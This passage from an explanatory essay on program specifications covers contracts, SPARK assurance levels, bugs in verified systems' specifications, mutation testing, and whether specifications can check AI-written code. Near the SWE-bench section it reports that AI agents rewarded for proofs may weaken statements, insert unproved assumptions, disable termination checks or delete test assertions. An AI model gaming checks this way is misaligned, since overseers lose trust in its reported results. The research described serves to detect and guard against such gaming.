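Carr and colleagues illustrate how such a check helps with a simplified queue class whose constructor receives a list and stores it for later. If the list is null, the program crashes only when another method tries to sort it, far from the original mistake. With `Contract.Requires(items != null)` at the start of the constructor, the program stops as soon as it receives the null list.

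The benefit of stronger clauses is less certain, especially outside libraries of data structures. Sando's developers, for example, also have unit tests, in which they can state the expected result for one input without finding a rule that covers every input. The developer whom Schiller and colleagues interviewed thought contracts had helped the team find bugs sooner, even though nearly all of them were presence checks.

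It seems reasonable, then, for many application programmers to write null checks first and add stronger clauses only where a mistake would be serious or the right answer is easy to state. This doesn't justify leaving out the easy cases, such as the bank deposit. And the Sando developer had never heard of the static checker, so they can't have weighed its benefits.

Meyer's view is more optimistic than any of these explanations. He says programmers use contracts "as a matter of course" where the environment supports them, and he emphasizes languages with built-in contracts. Eiffel's postconditions do contain relatively few null checks, but we can't tell how much of that is due to the language and how much to the people who choose it.

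Writing contracts seems to take some discipline, even for Eiffel users. A commenter under Meyer's post, who had developed in Eiffel for more than three years, recommended writing the code first and the contracts afterwards, holding "contract reviews", and resisting the initial urge to skip contracts. They said programmers come to depend on contracts over time.

### What happens when the language handles null?

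Schiller and colleagues suggest that null checks may crowd out better contract clauses. Programmers have limited time and don't want to fill their code with contracts, so they may stop after writing several null checks. If this is right, programmers should write more of the other clauses once they no longer need null checks.

Several languages make this possible with non-null types. In Kotlin, a variable of type `String` always holds a string, while one of type `String?` may also hold null. The compiler won't let a programmer call a method on a `String?` without dealing with null first. Eiffel has a similar feature called attached types. C# 8.0 added nullable reference types, which Microsoft's *Try out Nullable Reference Types* (2019) calls the biggest feature of that release. The C# compiler gives warnings but adds no checks at run time.

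Spec# had non-null types years earlier. Barnett and colleagues report that users almost universally liked them, except when they had to convert old code. The researchers first let ordinary types include null, as in C#, but found their own programs less cluttered when non-null was the default.

Converting old code to non-null types can use up some of the time they save. Schiller describes students who used a null checker on existing Java projects. All the students removed defects, but they also wrote unnecessary annotations, and some silenced a warning by making the program skip a block of code whenever a value was null, which prevents the crash but leaves the underlying mistake. Of 28 students, nine said the checker would be more useful throughout development than at the end.

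Non-null types clearly reduce the number of null checks, which were far rarer among the preconditions of the Kotlin apps than among those of the Java apps. But this difference doesn't show that Kotlin programmers write richer contracts. For example, the precondition of the Eiffel routine that fetches an element from a list has one null check and two range checks. Attached types make the null check unnecessary, so the share of null checks falls from 33% to zero, although nobody has written a stronger clause.

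To test the crowding-out idea, researchers would have to count the clauses per routine that aren't null checks, ideally in the same projects before and after the switch to non-null types. None of the contract studies discussed so far did this. The two C# case studies give some reason to doubt the idea, because both developers could have skipped the null checks and used their hour for other clauses.

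### What became of Code Contracts?

Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2009 that they had failed to get non-null types into Microsoft's languages but "had better luck" with contracts. Ten years later the situation had reversed. Microsoft's *Code contracts (.NET Framework)* now states that .NET 5 and later don't support Code Contracts, and recommends nullable reference types instead.

The library had attracted plenty of interest. The download page, RiSE's *Code Contracts for .NET*, lists 240,909 installs, although many of the people who installed it may never have used it in a real project. According to a developer's blog post, *dotnet code contracts are fading out* (2017), the library declined because somebody had to rework the tools for every new version of Visual Studio and C#, and nobody from the community took over after Microsoft made the project open source.

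Immo Landwerth, a program manager for .NET, gave another reason in a GitHub comment quoted in the online discussion *how to properly use code contracts in net core*. Microsoft had found that people overwhelmingly used Code Contracts to handle null, which agrees with Schiller and colleagues' count. Nullable reference types would handle null instead, but they can't express other contracts, such as `sum >= 0` and the postcondition of the bank deposit. Because most programmers had stopped at null checks, those who wrote stronger contracts lost official support for them.

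C++ has moved in the opposite direction. In February 2025 its standards committee voted to add contracts (preconditions, postconditions and assertions) to the draft of C++26. The design has no class invariants, and a postcondition can't refer directly to a value from before the call. A C++ programmer can write the deposit's precondition as `pre (sum >= 0)`, but to check that the balance has grown by the right amount, they have to save the old balance in a variable and write an assertion inside the function, much as in Java.

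## Are specifications written for formal proof stronger?

Programmers who specify code to prove it correct seem to write stronger specifications than other programmers, but they often leave gaps. Researchers have found mistakes in the specifications of at least eight verified systems. One was an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, whose specification would have allowed it to turn every message into a single zero byte.

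### What SPARK users choose to prove

Formal proof doesn't require a full functional specification. Users of SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for verification, can choose how much to prove. *Implementation Guidance for the Adoption of SPARK*, a booklet by AdaCore and the defence group Thales, describes five levels of assurance, each with greater benefits and costs than the one before. The last column applies the levels to the bank deposit.

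| Level | What the tools check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code uses only the SPARK subset of Ada | Nothing about the balance |
| Bronze | Variables have values before use, and data flows correctly | The balance has a value before the routine reads it |
| Silver | No runtime errors can occur | The new balance can't be too large to store |
| Gold | Key integrity properties hold | The balance never becomes negative |
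| Platinum | The code satisfies a complete specification | The balance grows by exactly the amount deposited |

A routine that credited only half of each deposit would pass at every level except Platinum. Silver serves much the same purpose as null checks and range checks, since it rules out crashes but not wrong results. Unlike those checks, a proof covers every possible run.

AdaCore's *New SPARK Adoption Guidance Published* recommends Bronze for as much of the code as possible and Silver for critical software, such as programs that must meet aviation or rail standards. At that time the booklet had four levels, the highest being Gold.

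The few projects with published levels mostly fit this advice. *Levels of Software Assurance in SPARK* (2017), a slide presentation, lists three projects at Altran UK, an engineering company that has used SPARK since the 1990s. Software for the C-130J military transport aircraft reached Bronze for Lockheed Martin and Gold for the Royal Air Force and BAE Systems. The air traffic control system iFACTS reached Silver. SHOLIS, a 1995 system that helps ships' crews operate helicopters safely, was the first to reach Gold. Thales aimed for Stone when it tried SPARK on 300,000 lines of radar software, and even that took several days of manual restructuring.

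According to AdaCore, Altran UK typically uses the highest levels only for software with the highest safety ratings. The chip maker NVIDIA may be more ambitious. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* describes writing a program's requirements in SPARK and proving that the code is consistent with them, as part of work on a safety standard for cars. NVIDIA's process documents also define "SPARK Platinum", but we can't tell from this how much of its code reaches that level.

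These examples come from companies that sell or use SPARK, so they probably aren't typical of all its users. Still, they show that experts with a powerful verifier often choose to prove much less than full correctness.

### A library with complete specifications

Polikarpova, Tschannen and Furia (2018, *A fully verified container library*) wrote and verified EiffelBase2, an Eiffel library of lists, sets, tables and similar structures, with 46 classes, 135 public routines and more than 8,000 lines of code. They used the same kind of mathematical model as in the earlier experiment on strong contracts, but they proved that the code satisfied every contract instead of testing it.

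For example, one routine adds an element to the end of a linked list. Its postcondition requires the new sequence to be the old sequence followed by that element, and its frame condition forbids any other visible change. Together, these conditions are far stronger than the postcondition of the insertion routine in Eiffel's original library.

EiffelBase2 has 1.4 lines of specification per line of code. The 90 C# projects had one clause per 80 lines, so EiffelBase2's specifications are roughly a hundred times as dense, although a clause and a line aren't quite the same unit. Some of the extra text doesn't make the library's guarantees stronger. Several of the ten clauses in the linked list's class invariant connect the abstract sequence to the cells that store it or control which objects may change those cells, which is information needed for verification but not for using the list.

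Even research on verified data structures does not always use complete specifications. Polikarpova and colleagues point out that an earlier project on realistic lists and trees never proved that its list-reversal routines reverse the order of the elements.

### The requirement missing from IronFleet

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that each keep copies of the same data on several servers. They found 16 bugs, of which 11 were in the code connecting the verified parts to the network and disk, three in the verification tools and two in specifications.

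More than eight months of searching revealed no bugs in the protocols that coordinate the verified systems' servers. Developers of four widely used unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. The unverified systems have more features and far more users, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the proofs prevented mistakes in the parts they covered.

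IronFleet's specification bug concerned repeated requests. Suppose a bank kept its accounts on such a system.

1. A customer's program asks the servers to deposit 50.
2. The servers add 50 to the account, but the network loses their reply.
3. The program gets no answer, so it sends the request again.
4. If the servers treat this as a new request, they add another 50.

Systems of this kind usually avoid the problem by numbering each client's requests so that the servers can recognise a repeat. IronFleet's code prevented repeats, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. They also combined the specification with that of IronFleet's example application, a counter, and proved that together they allowed a single request to leave the counter at any value.

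IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but didn't consider it a bug. They already knew about it and said the application running on the servers could handle repeated requests itself. They also had a different understanding of linearizability, the standard property they were trying to prove, and didn't think it covered such requests. In response to the report, they added a comment explaining what the specification left out.

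That is a reasonable defence of the specification as a deliberate choice. But Fonseca and colleagues were studying the system closely and hadn't found the omission obvious. Someone building an application on IronFleet could easily have relied on a guarantee that nobody had proved and that a later code change could remove without warning.

The specification bug in Chapar was a simple mistake in an example program where one client uploads a photo and then posts the message "Uploaded". A second client reads the message and, if it is "Uploaded", should check that the photo is there. The programmer instead asserted that the message wasn't empty, which was always true at that point. Even the corrected assertion checks only that the photo is present.

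### Ten bugs in six verified systems

Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, in *IronSpec* (2024), built tools for finding bugs in specifications and tried them on six open-source systems verified in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They found ten specification bugs, at least one in each system, and the systems' developers confirmed them all.

| System | Bugs | Example of what was wrong |
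|---|---|---|
| AWS Encryption SDK | 2 | Encryption could return a single zero byte for any message |
| TrueSat, a logic solver | 2 | A routine that builds a formula could ignore its input |
| Eth2.0, part of the Ethereum blockchain | 1 | Parts of a routine's result could have any value |
| QBFT, a protocol for blockchains | 3 | An attacker could use honest participants' signatures without having received them |
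| Distributed Validator, also for Ethereum | 1 | The specification didn't properly limit the votes an attacker could create |
| daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | Two operations could return an error every time |

A simple check that doesn't need the verifier found five of the bugs. It reports whether a routine's postconditions leave out any input or any part of the output. In most of these cases, the routine returned an object with many fields and the postconditions covered only some of them. The researchers then confirmed each bug by writing a wrong implementation that the verifier accepted.

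The code for these five seemed to be correct, so the gaps had done no harm yet. But Goldweber and colleagues mention a blockchain finance program, run by Notional Finance, that was found in 2022 to let people spend the same money twice, even though its developers had verified it. Part of the specification was always true, so it placed no requirement on the code.

A specification can also be too strong. To prove that QBFT is safe, its developers had to specify what an attacker can do, and they restricted the attacker too much in one respect. When Goldweber and colleagues corrected this, the safety proof failed, because the specification also gave the attacker a power it shouldn't have had, and the first mistake had hidden the second.

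Such large gaps survive in systems that experts have verified, perhaps partly because a verifier exposes a routine's weak contract mainly when the proof of another routine depends on it. The outermost routines, such as AWS's encryption and decryption routines, don't get this check unless other verified code calls them. EiffelBase2's developers also verified about 2,700 lines of code that uses their library, which would have exposed some weak contracts.

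### Breaking the program on purpose

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) measured the strength of Dafny specifications with mutation testing, a technique that programmers normally use to judge their tests. The tool makes one small change to a verified program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, swapping two variables or deleting a statement. It then runs the verifier on the changed program, called a mutant, with the specification unchanged. If the verifier rejects the mutant, the mutant is "killed". If the verifier accepts it, the mutant survives, and the specification may be too weak.

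One of the programs inserts a value into a search tree, a structure that keeps its values in order. The postcondition requires the result to be a valid search tree but doesn't require it to contain the new value, so a mutant that returns the old tree unchanged survives.

The researchers applied 40 kinds of change to 794 programs, most of them from the DafnyBench collection, and produced 118,458 mutants. On average, a program's specification killed 82% of its mutants, excluding mutants that were invalid programs or took too long to verify. Pooling the mutants gives 72%, so the specifications of programs with many mutants tended to kill a smaller share of them.

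Neither figure measures the share of the programs' behaviour that the specifications describe. Some mutants survive because the change makes no difference. For example, a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of one while `i < n` does the same thing if the condition becomes `i != n`, as long as `n` isn't negative. Other mutants fail verification for reasons unrelated to the postcondition. Dafny rejects any program that might read past the end of an array, even if its programmer wrote no contracts, and a change may break a loop invariant that is stronger than the postcondition.

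Amaral and colleagues therefore picked 24 files at random and examined all 284 surviving mutants in methods that had postconditions. Of these, 157 behaved exactly like the original, and 50 were inconclusive. The other 77 revealed five weak specifications, each in a different file. Language models had written four of them, and the fifth was the search tree, from a GitHub project.

About three quarters of DafnyBench comes from real projects. If the 24 files resembled the whole dataset, about 18 of them came from real projects, and only one had a confirmed weakness. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small and the check didn't cover methods without postconditions. DafnyBench also includes introductory exercises by people learning Dafny, so the result doesn't measure what experts write.

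Mutation can also miss serious gaps. Fonseca and colleagues built a simpler tool that disabled random pieces of IronFleet's code, and it rediscovered the problem with repeated requests. But the changes had to match in several places before the verifier would accept them, and for one function this took 8,015 attempts on average. MutDafny makes only one change at a time, so it probably wouldn't have found this gap. Changing the code also can't reveal a requirement that both the code and the specification lack.

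Goldweber and colleagues also used mutation, but they changed the specification instead of the code. If a program still satisfies a stronger specification, the original may have been too weak. Of the 61 changes that survived across their experiments, they judged 13 to be false alarms. Irrelevant changes are easier to discard automatically in a specification than in code, because the verifier can often show that a changed condition is no stronger than the original.

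### Proving that a specification is weak or strong

A surviving mutant only suggests that a specification is weak. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, look for evidence that anyone can check. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one result for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some valid input. Their definition of a strong specification is close to the Eiffel experiment's definition of a complete contract.

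To show that a specification is weak, their tool looks for a second program that also satisfies it and an input on which the two programs give different results. For CodeGuru's deposit method, the second program could be the faulty one that always adds 1. If 50 is deposited into an empty account, the correct program leaves a balance of 50 and the faulty one leaves 1. The certificate consists of the second program and this input.

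To show that a specification is strong, the tool writes a small test routine that calls the method twice with the same input. The verifier must prove that the results are equal, using only the contract. Write P(x) for "the precondition accepts input x" and Q(x, y) for "the postcondition accepts result y for input x". The verifier has to prove, for every x, y₁ and y₂:

P(x) and Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂) together imply y₁ = y₂.

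With the Eiffel postcondition, both results must equal `old balance + sum`, so they equal each other. CodeGuru's postcondition guarantees only that both are greater than the old balance, so the proof fails. A failed proof doesn't by itself show that a specification is weak, because the verifier may just need more help.

The researchers obtained certificates for all 3,910 methods in their dataset, 587 of them strong and 3,323 weak. The tool found 91% of the certificates automatically. A language model supplied nearly all the others, and the researchers checked every certificate with the same validator. But language models had also written the specifications, so these totals don't measure how strong human-written ones are.

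These results give some evidence of how well people judge strength. Human reviewers had previously decided whether the specifications for 218 of the methods captured the task. The published figures imply that the reviewers called 185 specifications strong, and that Silva and colleagues certified 19 of those (10%) as weak. Those 19 make up 37% of the 51 specifications certified as weak. Some of them may not be mistakes, since a task can have several acceptable answers. For example, if a method may return any matching item in a list, its specification should be weak in this sense.

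One disagreement went in the other direction, with the tool certifying as strong a specification that the reviewers had called weak. Both were right in their own terms, because the specification allowed only one result for each input, but that result was wrong. The tool would also certify `balance = old balance - sum` as a strong postcondition for a deposit. The method can show that a specification is precise, but a person still has to check it against the program's purpose.

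### How much stronger?

No study discussed here had verification specialists and ordinary programmers specify the same programs, so we can't reliably measure the difference. As a rough comparison, 49% of methods, functions and similar units in MutDafny's dataset had a postcondition, against 24% of routines in the median revision of EiffelBase, which has better contracts than most libraries. Many of the Dafny functions without postconditions don't need them, so the real gap is probably larger.

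*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* describes checking specifications by running them on large numbers of generated examples. This flagged about 10% of the published, human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks for verified programs as requiring too little. The test may have missed other weak specifications, and benchmark tasks are usually small and clearly defined. Even so, the result suggests that these specifications are stronger than those in the C# projects, where about three quarters of the clauses only checked that data was present.

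The programmer's purpose seems to matter more than expertise. SPARK specialists who aim for Silver have little reason to describe a program's results, while the bachelor's student who was asked for complete contracts learned to write good ones in about eight hours. *Not All Specifications Are Created Equal* (2024) also suggests this. It reports on introducing formal verification to experienced developers of financial programs on a blockchain. They held three different views of what a specification is, which affected the kinds they wrote.

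## What does this imply for specifications that experts write to check AI output?

Some programmers now want to accept AI-written code without reading every line, as long as it satisfies a specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. A proof checker is a small program that rejects invalid proofs, so a language model's mistakes in a proof do little harm. But the checker can't check whether the specification describes what people wanted, and the contracts programmers have written so far give reason to worry that it may not.

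1. Programmers who are free to write any contract mostly write presence checks.
2. Presence checks accept many wrong programs.
3. The same people will specify AI-written code, and in the same way.
4. So their specifications will accept wrong AI output.

The first step is roughly right and the second is sound. The third is doubtful, because people write differently when acceptance depends on the specification, and because AI can write the first draft. AI drafting also changes the problem, since a person then has to notice what is missing from clauses they didn't write.

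### Preconditions don't constrain the AI's routine

The evidence for the first step is strongest in C#, where 73% of clauses only checked that data was present. But 68% of all clauses were in preconditions, which the caller must satisfy. If an AI system writes a sorting routine, the precondition "the list is not null" can't rule out any version of that routine, and it makes the AI's job slightly easier. The same precondition is useful when the AI writes code that calls the routine.

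Anyone deciding whether to accept the routine itself has to rely on its postconditions. Programmers write fewer of these in C#, and 18% of the ones they write merely repeat the code, which is no help if the code is wrong. So for AI-written routines, the missing postconditions are a bigger problem than the large number of null checks.

### Which wrong sorting programs get through?

Suppose an AI system has to sort [3,1,3] into [1,3,3]. The table shows whether each of five faulty programs satisfies each of the four postconditions from the earlier sorting example.

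| Faulty program | Result | Not null | Same length | Same length and in order | In order and a rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns nothing | null | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Sorts but drops repeated values | [1,3] | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Returns the list unchanged | [3,1,3] | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Sorts in descending order | [3,3,1] | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
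| Fills the list with its smallest value | [1,1,1] | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The presence check catches one of the five. It misses code that drops repeated values, which is an easy mistake to make, for instance by storing the values in a set.

How much this matters depends on how often the AI is wrong in the first place. Let w be the share of its programs that are wrong, and c the share of those wrong programs that the specification rejects. If the specification accepts every correct program, the share of accepted programs that are wrong is

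w(1 − c) / (1 − wc).

If 10 out of 100 programs are wrong and the specification catches half of them, it accepts 95 programs, of which 5 (5.3%) are wrong. If it catches none, it accepts all 100, and 10% are wrong. But on easy tasks, where the AI might get only one program in 100 wrong, even a specification that catches nothing leaves just 1% wrong, so the argument's conclusion can be true and still matter little.

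The formula assumes that the specification doesn't influence which mistakes the AI makes. That assumption may fail if developers train a model to satisfy specifications, or let it retry until something passes. A model is unlikely to fill a list with its smallest value by accident, but doing so is one way to pass a check for length and order. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that rewarding an AI agent for completing a proof gives it an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, but other researchers have also guarded against this kind of behavior. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, added safeguards to stop models from inserting unproved assumptions, switching off the check that a program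 finishes, or deleting test assertions.

### What happened when researchers strengthened the tests?

The best large-scale evidence on weak human-written checks of AI code comes from tests, not contracts. A test specifies the right result for one input and nothing about any other, while a contract covers every input but may require very little. We therefore can't infer from the failure rates below how many wrong programs would satisfy a contract.

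SWE-bench is a benchmark built from real problem reports in open-source Python projects. An AI system receives the report and the project's code and proposes a change, called a patch. The problem counts as solved if the patched program passes a set of tests, including those the project's developers wrote for their own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people screened for quality.

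Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined accepted patches from three AI tools. The benchmark runs only part of the developers' test suite, and 7.8% of the accepted patches failed the full suite. The researchers also generated new tests to compare the AI patches with the human fixes, and found that 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently from the human fix on some input. On inspection, 28.6% of the patches that differed were certainly wrong. They estimated that the two problems together made the reported success rates 6.2 percentage points too high.

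In *UTBoost* (2025), Yu, Zhu and colleagues used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench. These exposed 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had accepted. The corrections affected 24.4% of the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and 40.9% of those on the leaderboard for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) created patches that looked plausible but were wrong, then wrote tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.7% of the patches that had previously passed, and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

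These studies suggest that roughly 10 to 20 percent of accepted patches were wrong. That is a serious error rate, and these tests check actual results, which a null check doesn't do. The true share could be higher, because the new tests may have gaps too, or lower, because a new test can wrongly reject a correct patch. The developers' own tests sometimes reject correct patches too. When OpenAI audited tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its models often failed, it found that more than half had tests that rejected correct solutions.

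Code can also pass a project's tests and still be unacceptable to its maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to review AI-written patches. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of their objections concerned code quality rather than wrong behaviour, so this figure doesn't measure how many patches were incorrect.

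The SWE-bench results support the argument only in part. They show that checks people wrote for one purpose can work badly for another. The developers wrote their tests to accompany a fix they understood, not to judge changes by an unknown author. We don't know how much better the tests would have been if the developers had known that tests alone would decide which changes to accept.

*AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* proposes replacing the tests in these benchmarks with proofs. This would solve the problem of untested inputs, because a proof covers every input, and a proof that the code violates its specification provides an input on which it fails. But if the specification says only that a sorting program never returns null, every program in the table except the first could still be proved to meet it.

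### Would people specify AI code in the same way?

The contracts in the earlier counts were optional. Programmers mostly wrote them for their own code, which they already understood and usually had tests for. Leaving out a postcondition caused them no immediate problems. Someone who accepts code without reading it has much more reason to write one, and the SPARK and Eiffel examples show that people do write strong specifications when that is their task.

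In *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, Crichton (2026) specified a bitset, a data structure that uses single bits to record which numbers belong to a set. Inserting the number 5, for example, sets the fifth bit to 1. The full functional specification requires the bitset to behave like an ordinary mathematical set. Crichton wrote it largely by hand and used AI heavily for the proofs. This is a sensible division of labour, though Crichton is an enthusiast and chose the bitset partly because it is easy to specify.

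Other incentives favour weak specifications. As Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verus-SpecGym*, a specification that is too strong can make a correct program fail verification, while one that is too weak can let a wrong program pass. Programmers notice an overly strong specification quickly because the AI can't finish the task, but they may not notice a weak one until the software fails in use. A team with a deadline will therefore tend to remove clauses that make verification fail and keep those that are too weak. The gaps in verified systems such as the AWS encryption library also show that experts can miss large omissions even when verification is the whole purpose.

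### AI can write the first draft

Writing a thorough contract used to take a lot of work, which was one plausible reason programmers stopped at null checks. AI has removed much of that work. In early 2025, Cramer and McIntyre asked GPT-4o to supply the loop invariants and assertions needed to prove programs that already had contracts (*Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*). It succeeded in 50.7% of cases.

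Faria and colleagues later asked models to write the contracts too. They removed all the contracts and proof annotations from 110 Dafny programs, averaging about 23 lines of code, and left the comments and tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced annotations that passed the verifier for 50.9% of the programs on the first attempt, at an average cost of about five US cents per call, and for 98.2% within eight rounds of repair. The two studies used different languages and programs, so their success rates aren't directly comparable, but the models' cost is very low compared with that of a person-month of work on EiffelBase.

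Passing the verifier would show little if the models had written only null checks, so Faria and colleagues used the tests to check the contracts. When a test calls a method, Dafny's verifier must prove the expected result from the method's contract alone, so the proof fails if the contract is too weak.

In the sorting example, a test might assert that sorting [3,1,2] gives [1,2,3]. The verifier can't prove this from "same length and in order", because that postcondition also allows [1,1,1]. The programmer learns that the contract is too weak without reading it. But this only works if the test's input exposes the weakness. A postcondition with the earlier mistake, "containing the same values" instead of "a rearrangement", passes the test with [3,1,2] and fails only when the input repeats a value, as in [3,1,1].

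Agarwal and colleagues tested specifications on 581 harder problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. They asked AI agents to write preconditions and postconditions for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, and then ran each specification on four kinds of example.

| Example | What the specification should do |
|---|---|
| A valid input | accept it |
| An invalid input | reject it |
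| A valid input with a correct output | accept the pair |
| A valid input with a wrong output | reject the pair |

Many of the examples came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. These exposed faulty specifications that the website's official tests missed. The best model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every example for 77.8% of the tasks. The other leading models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%, and open models for 21.5% to 25.5%. Some faulty specifications accepted wrong outputs, some rejected correct ones, and some left out assumptions about the input. The models often failed on problems for which they could write correct code.

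Results look better on other benchmarks. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that Claude Code produced "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in Clever, a benchmark for the proof language Lean. The gap between 98.8% and 77.8% may come from differences in the problems, the models or the standard for calling a specification valid. Newer models will probably do better on the Codeforces tasks, but even a small error rate matters if nobody checks the specification.

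AI-drafted properties can also find real bugs before anyone attempts a proof. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that infers general properties code should have and tests them on many generated inputs. The agent found bugs in the widely used Python libraries NumPy, SciPy and Pandas. The researchers checked the bugs extensively by hand before reporting them, so people still had to decide which failures were genuine.

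### Can people tell whether a draft is right?

Two of these studies use binary search, a fast way of finding a value in a sorted list, as an example. Suppose the program searches for 20 in the list [10,20,20,20,30], with positions numbered from 0. A draft postcondition requires that the list contain 20 at the position the program returns.

In Faria and colleagues' version, the method may return any position where the value occurs, so the postcondition is right. In Agarwal and colleagues' version, it should return the leftmost one, and the same postcondition is too weak because it accepts position 3 when the only correct answer is 1. A reviewer who looked only at the postcondition could not tell whether it was strong enough. They would have to compare it with the original request and notice the word "leftmost".

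A fault in the assumptions can be harder to spot. Tolmach and Klaus describe an example from FaithformBench, a set of tests for AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The system had to translate a deliberately false claim, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The system declared x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Similarly, if no caller can satisfy a contract's precondition, even a perfect postcondition guarantees nothing.

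Asking another AI system to review the specification helps only partly. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, a language model acting as judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that their examples caught.

There is less evidence about human reviewers. The students who judged Daikon's proposals on paper missed many of the incorrect ones, but those proposals came from an older kind of tool. Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, and colleagues built TiCoder to give people something easier to judge. It asks the user to approve or reject individual tests, then uses the answers to choose between candidate programs. For sorting, it might ask whether [3,1,3] should become [1,3,3]. Most people can answer that without knowing formal logic, and a "yes" rules out all five faulty programs in the earlier table.

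Fakhoury, Naik, Lahiri and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). Programmers who used it were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly, and they reported less mental effort. This is encouraging, but the study was small and its participants reviewed tests rather than contracts. Approving one example also doesn't establish what the code should do with other inputs.

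In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2024), Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues had models write postconditions from informal descriptions of Java methods. The postconditions caught 64 historical bugs from real projects. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Lahiri argues that checking specifications is now the main bottleneck, because only the user can say whether one is right. Lahiri proposes combining brief questions to the user with automatic measures of quality, such as how a specification performs on tests.

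Companies are already building products around human review of intent. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) presents a prototype, developed with Microsoft Research, in which a team spends longer on planning and signs off on what the software should do. An AI agent then writes the code and a proof, Verus checks the proof, and tests cover whatever the team can't prove. The project's diagram shows people spending much less time on final review, but a note says the proportions are illustrative, not measured. To show that the approach is safe, somebody would have to plant faults in the specifications and count how many the teams notice.

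### Using an older program as the specification

Experts don't have to write the difficult clauses when a trusted program already does the same task. For example, if a company wants AI to write a faster sorting routine, the postcondition can be `result = old_sort (input)`. That line is a full functional specification if the old routine is correct.

But old programs have bugs, and a replacement that had to match one exactly would have to reproduce them. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to translate parts of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean. Python has no precise written definition, so in practice CPython's behavior defines the language. By November 2026, a second agent had approved the translations of 4,071 functions. The work produced 418 bug reports about CPython, about 55 of which described ways that ordinary Python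 code could crash the program or corrupt its memory.

An older program can also be too strict a standard for checking new code. The SWE-bench study by Wang, Pradel and Liu used the human fix as the reference and found that nearly three in ten accepted patches behaved differently from it, but fewer than a third of those were certainly wrong. Many programs have more than one acceptable result, so somebody has to decide which differences matter. A new feature has no older program to compare with.

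### What did Anthropic and Theorem prove?

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described the largest example so far of AI-written proofs about everyday software. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The specifications came from fuzz tests, which are small programs that pass generated data to a library, usually to see whether it crashes. All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs such tests on open-source software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic turned the expected outcome of each existing test into a property of the compiled program. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them.

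The proof shows that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. This holds for a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. The proof doesn't cover other ways of using the library.

Anthropic and Theorem decided to prove that the tests always end normally, but the people who wrote the fuzz tests had already decided which parts of each library to run and which assertions to include. The method could cover so many libraries in large part because nobody had to write a new specification for each one.

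Most of this corresponds to SPARK's Silver level, which rules out runtime errors but not wrong results. All the faulty sorting programs in the table could pass, including the one that returns nothing, as long as the fuzz test didn't use the result. A test with a stronger assertion can prove more. For example, if a test compresses some data, decompresses it and asserts that the result matches the original, the proof establishes this for every input in range. The guarantee therefore depends on which assertions programmers chose to write, and the earlier studies of assertions give little reason to expect many as strong as this one.

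Even so, the no-crash proofs are valuable. Attackers often take over programs through memory errors, and a proof covers inputs that random testing would never reach. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a vulnerability in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. EconoTimes reports that the project took a few weeks.

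Anthropic also tried stronger specifications on two programs, which OpenNET describes.

| Code | What the proof requires | Where the requirement came from |
|---|---|---|
| 239 test programs for 123 libraries | A normal exit for any input under 64 MB | Existing fuzz tests |
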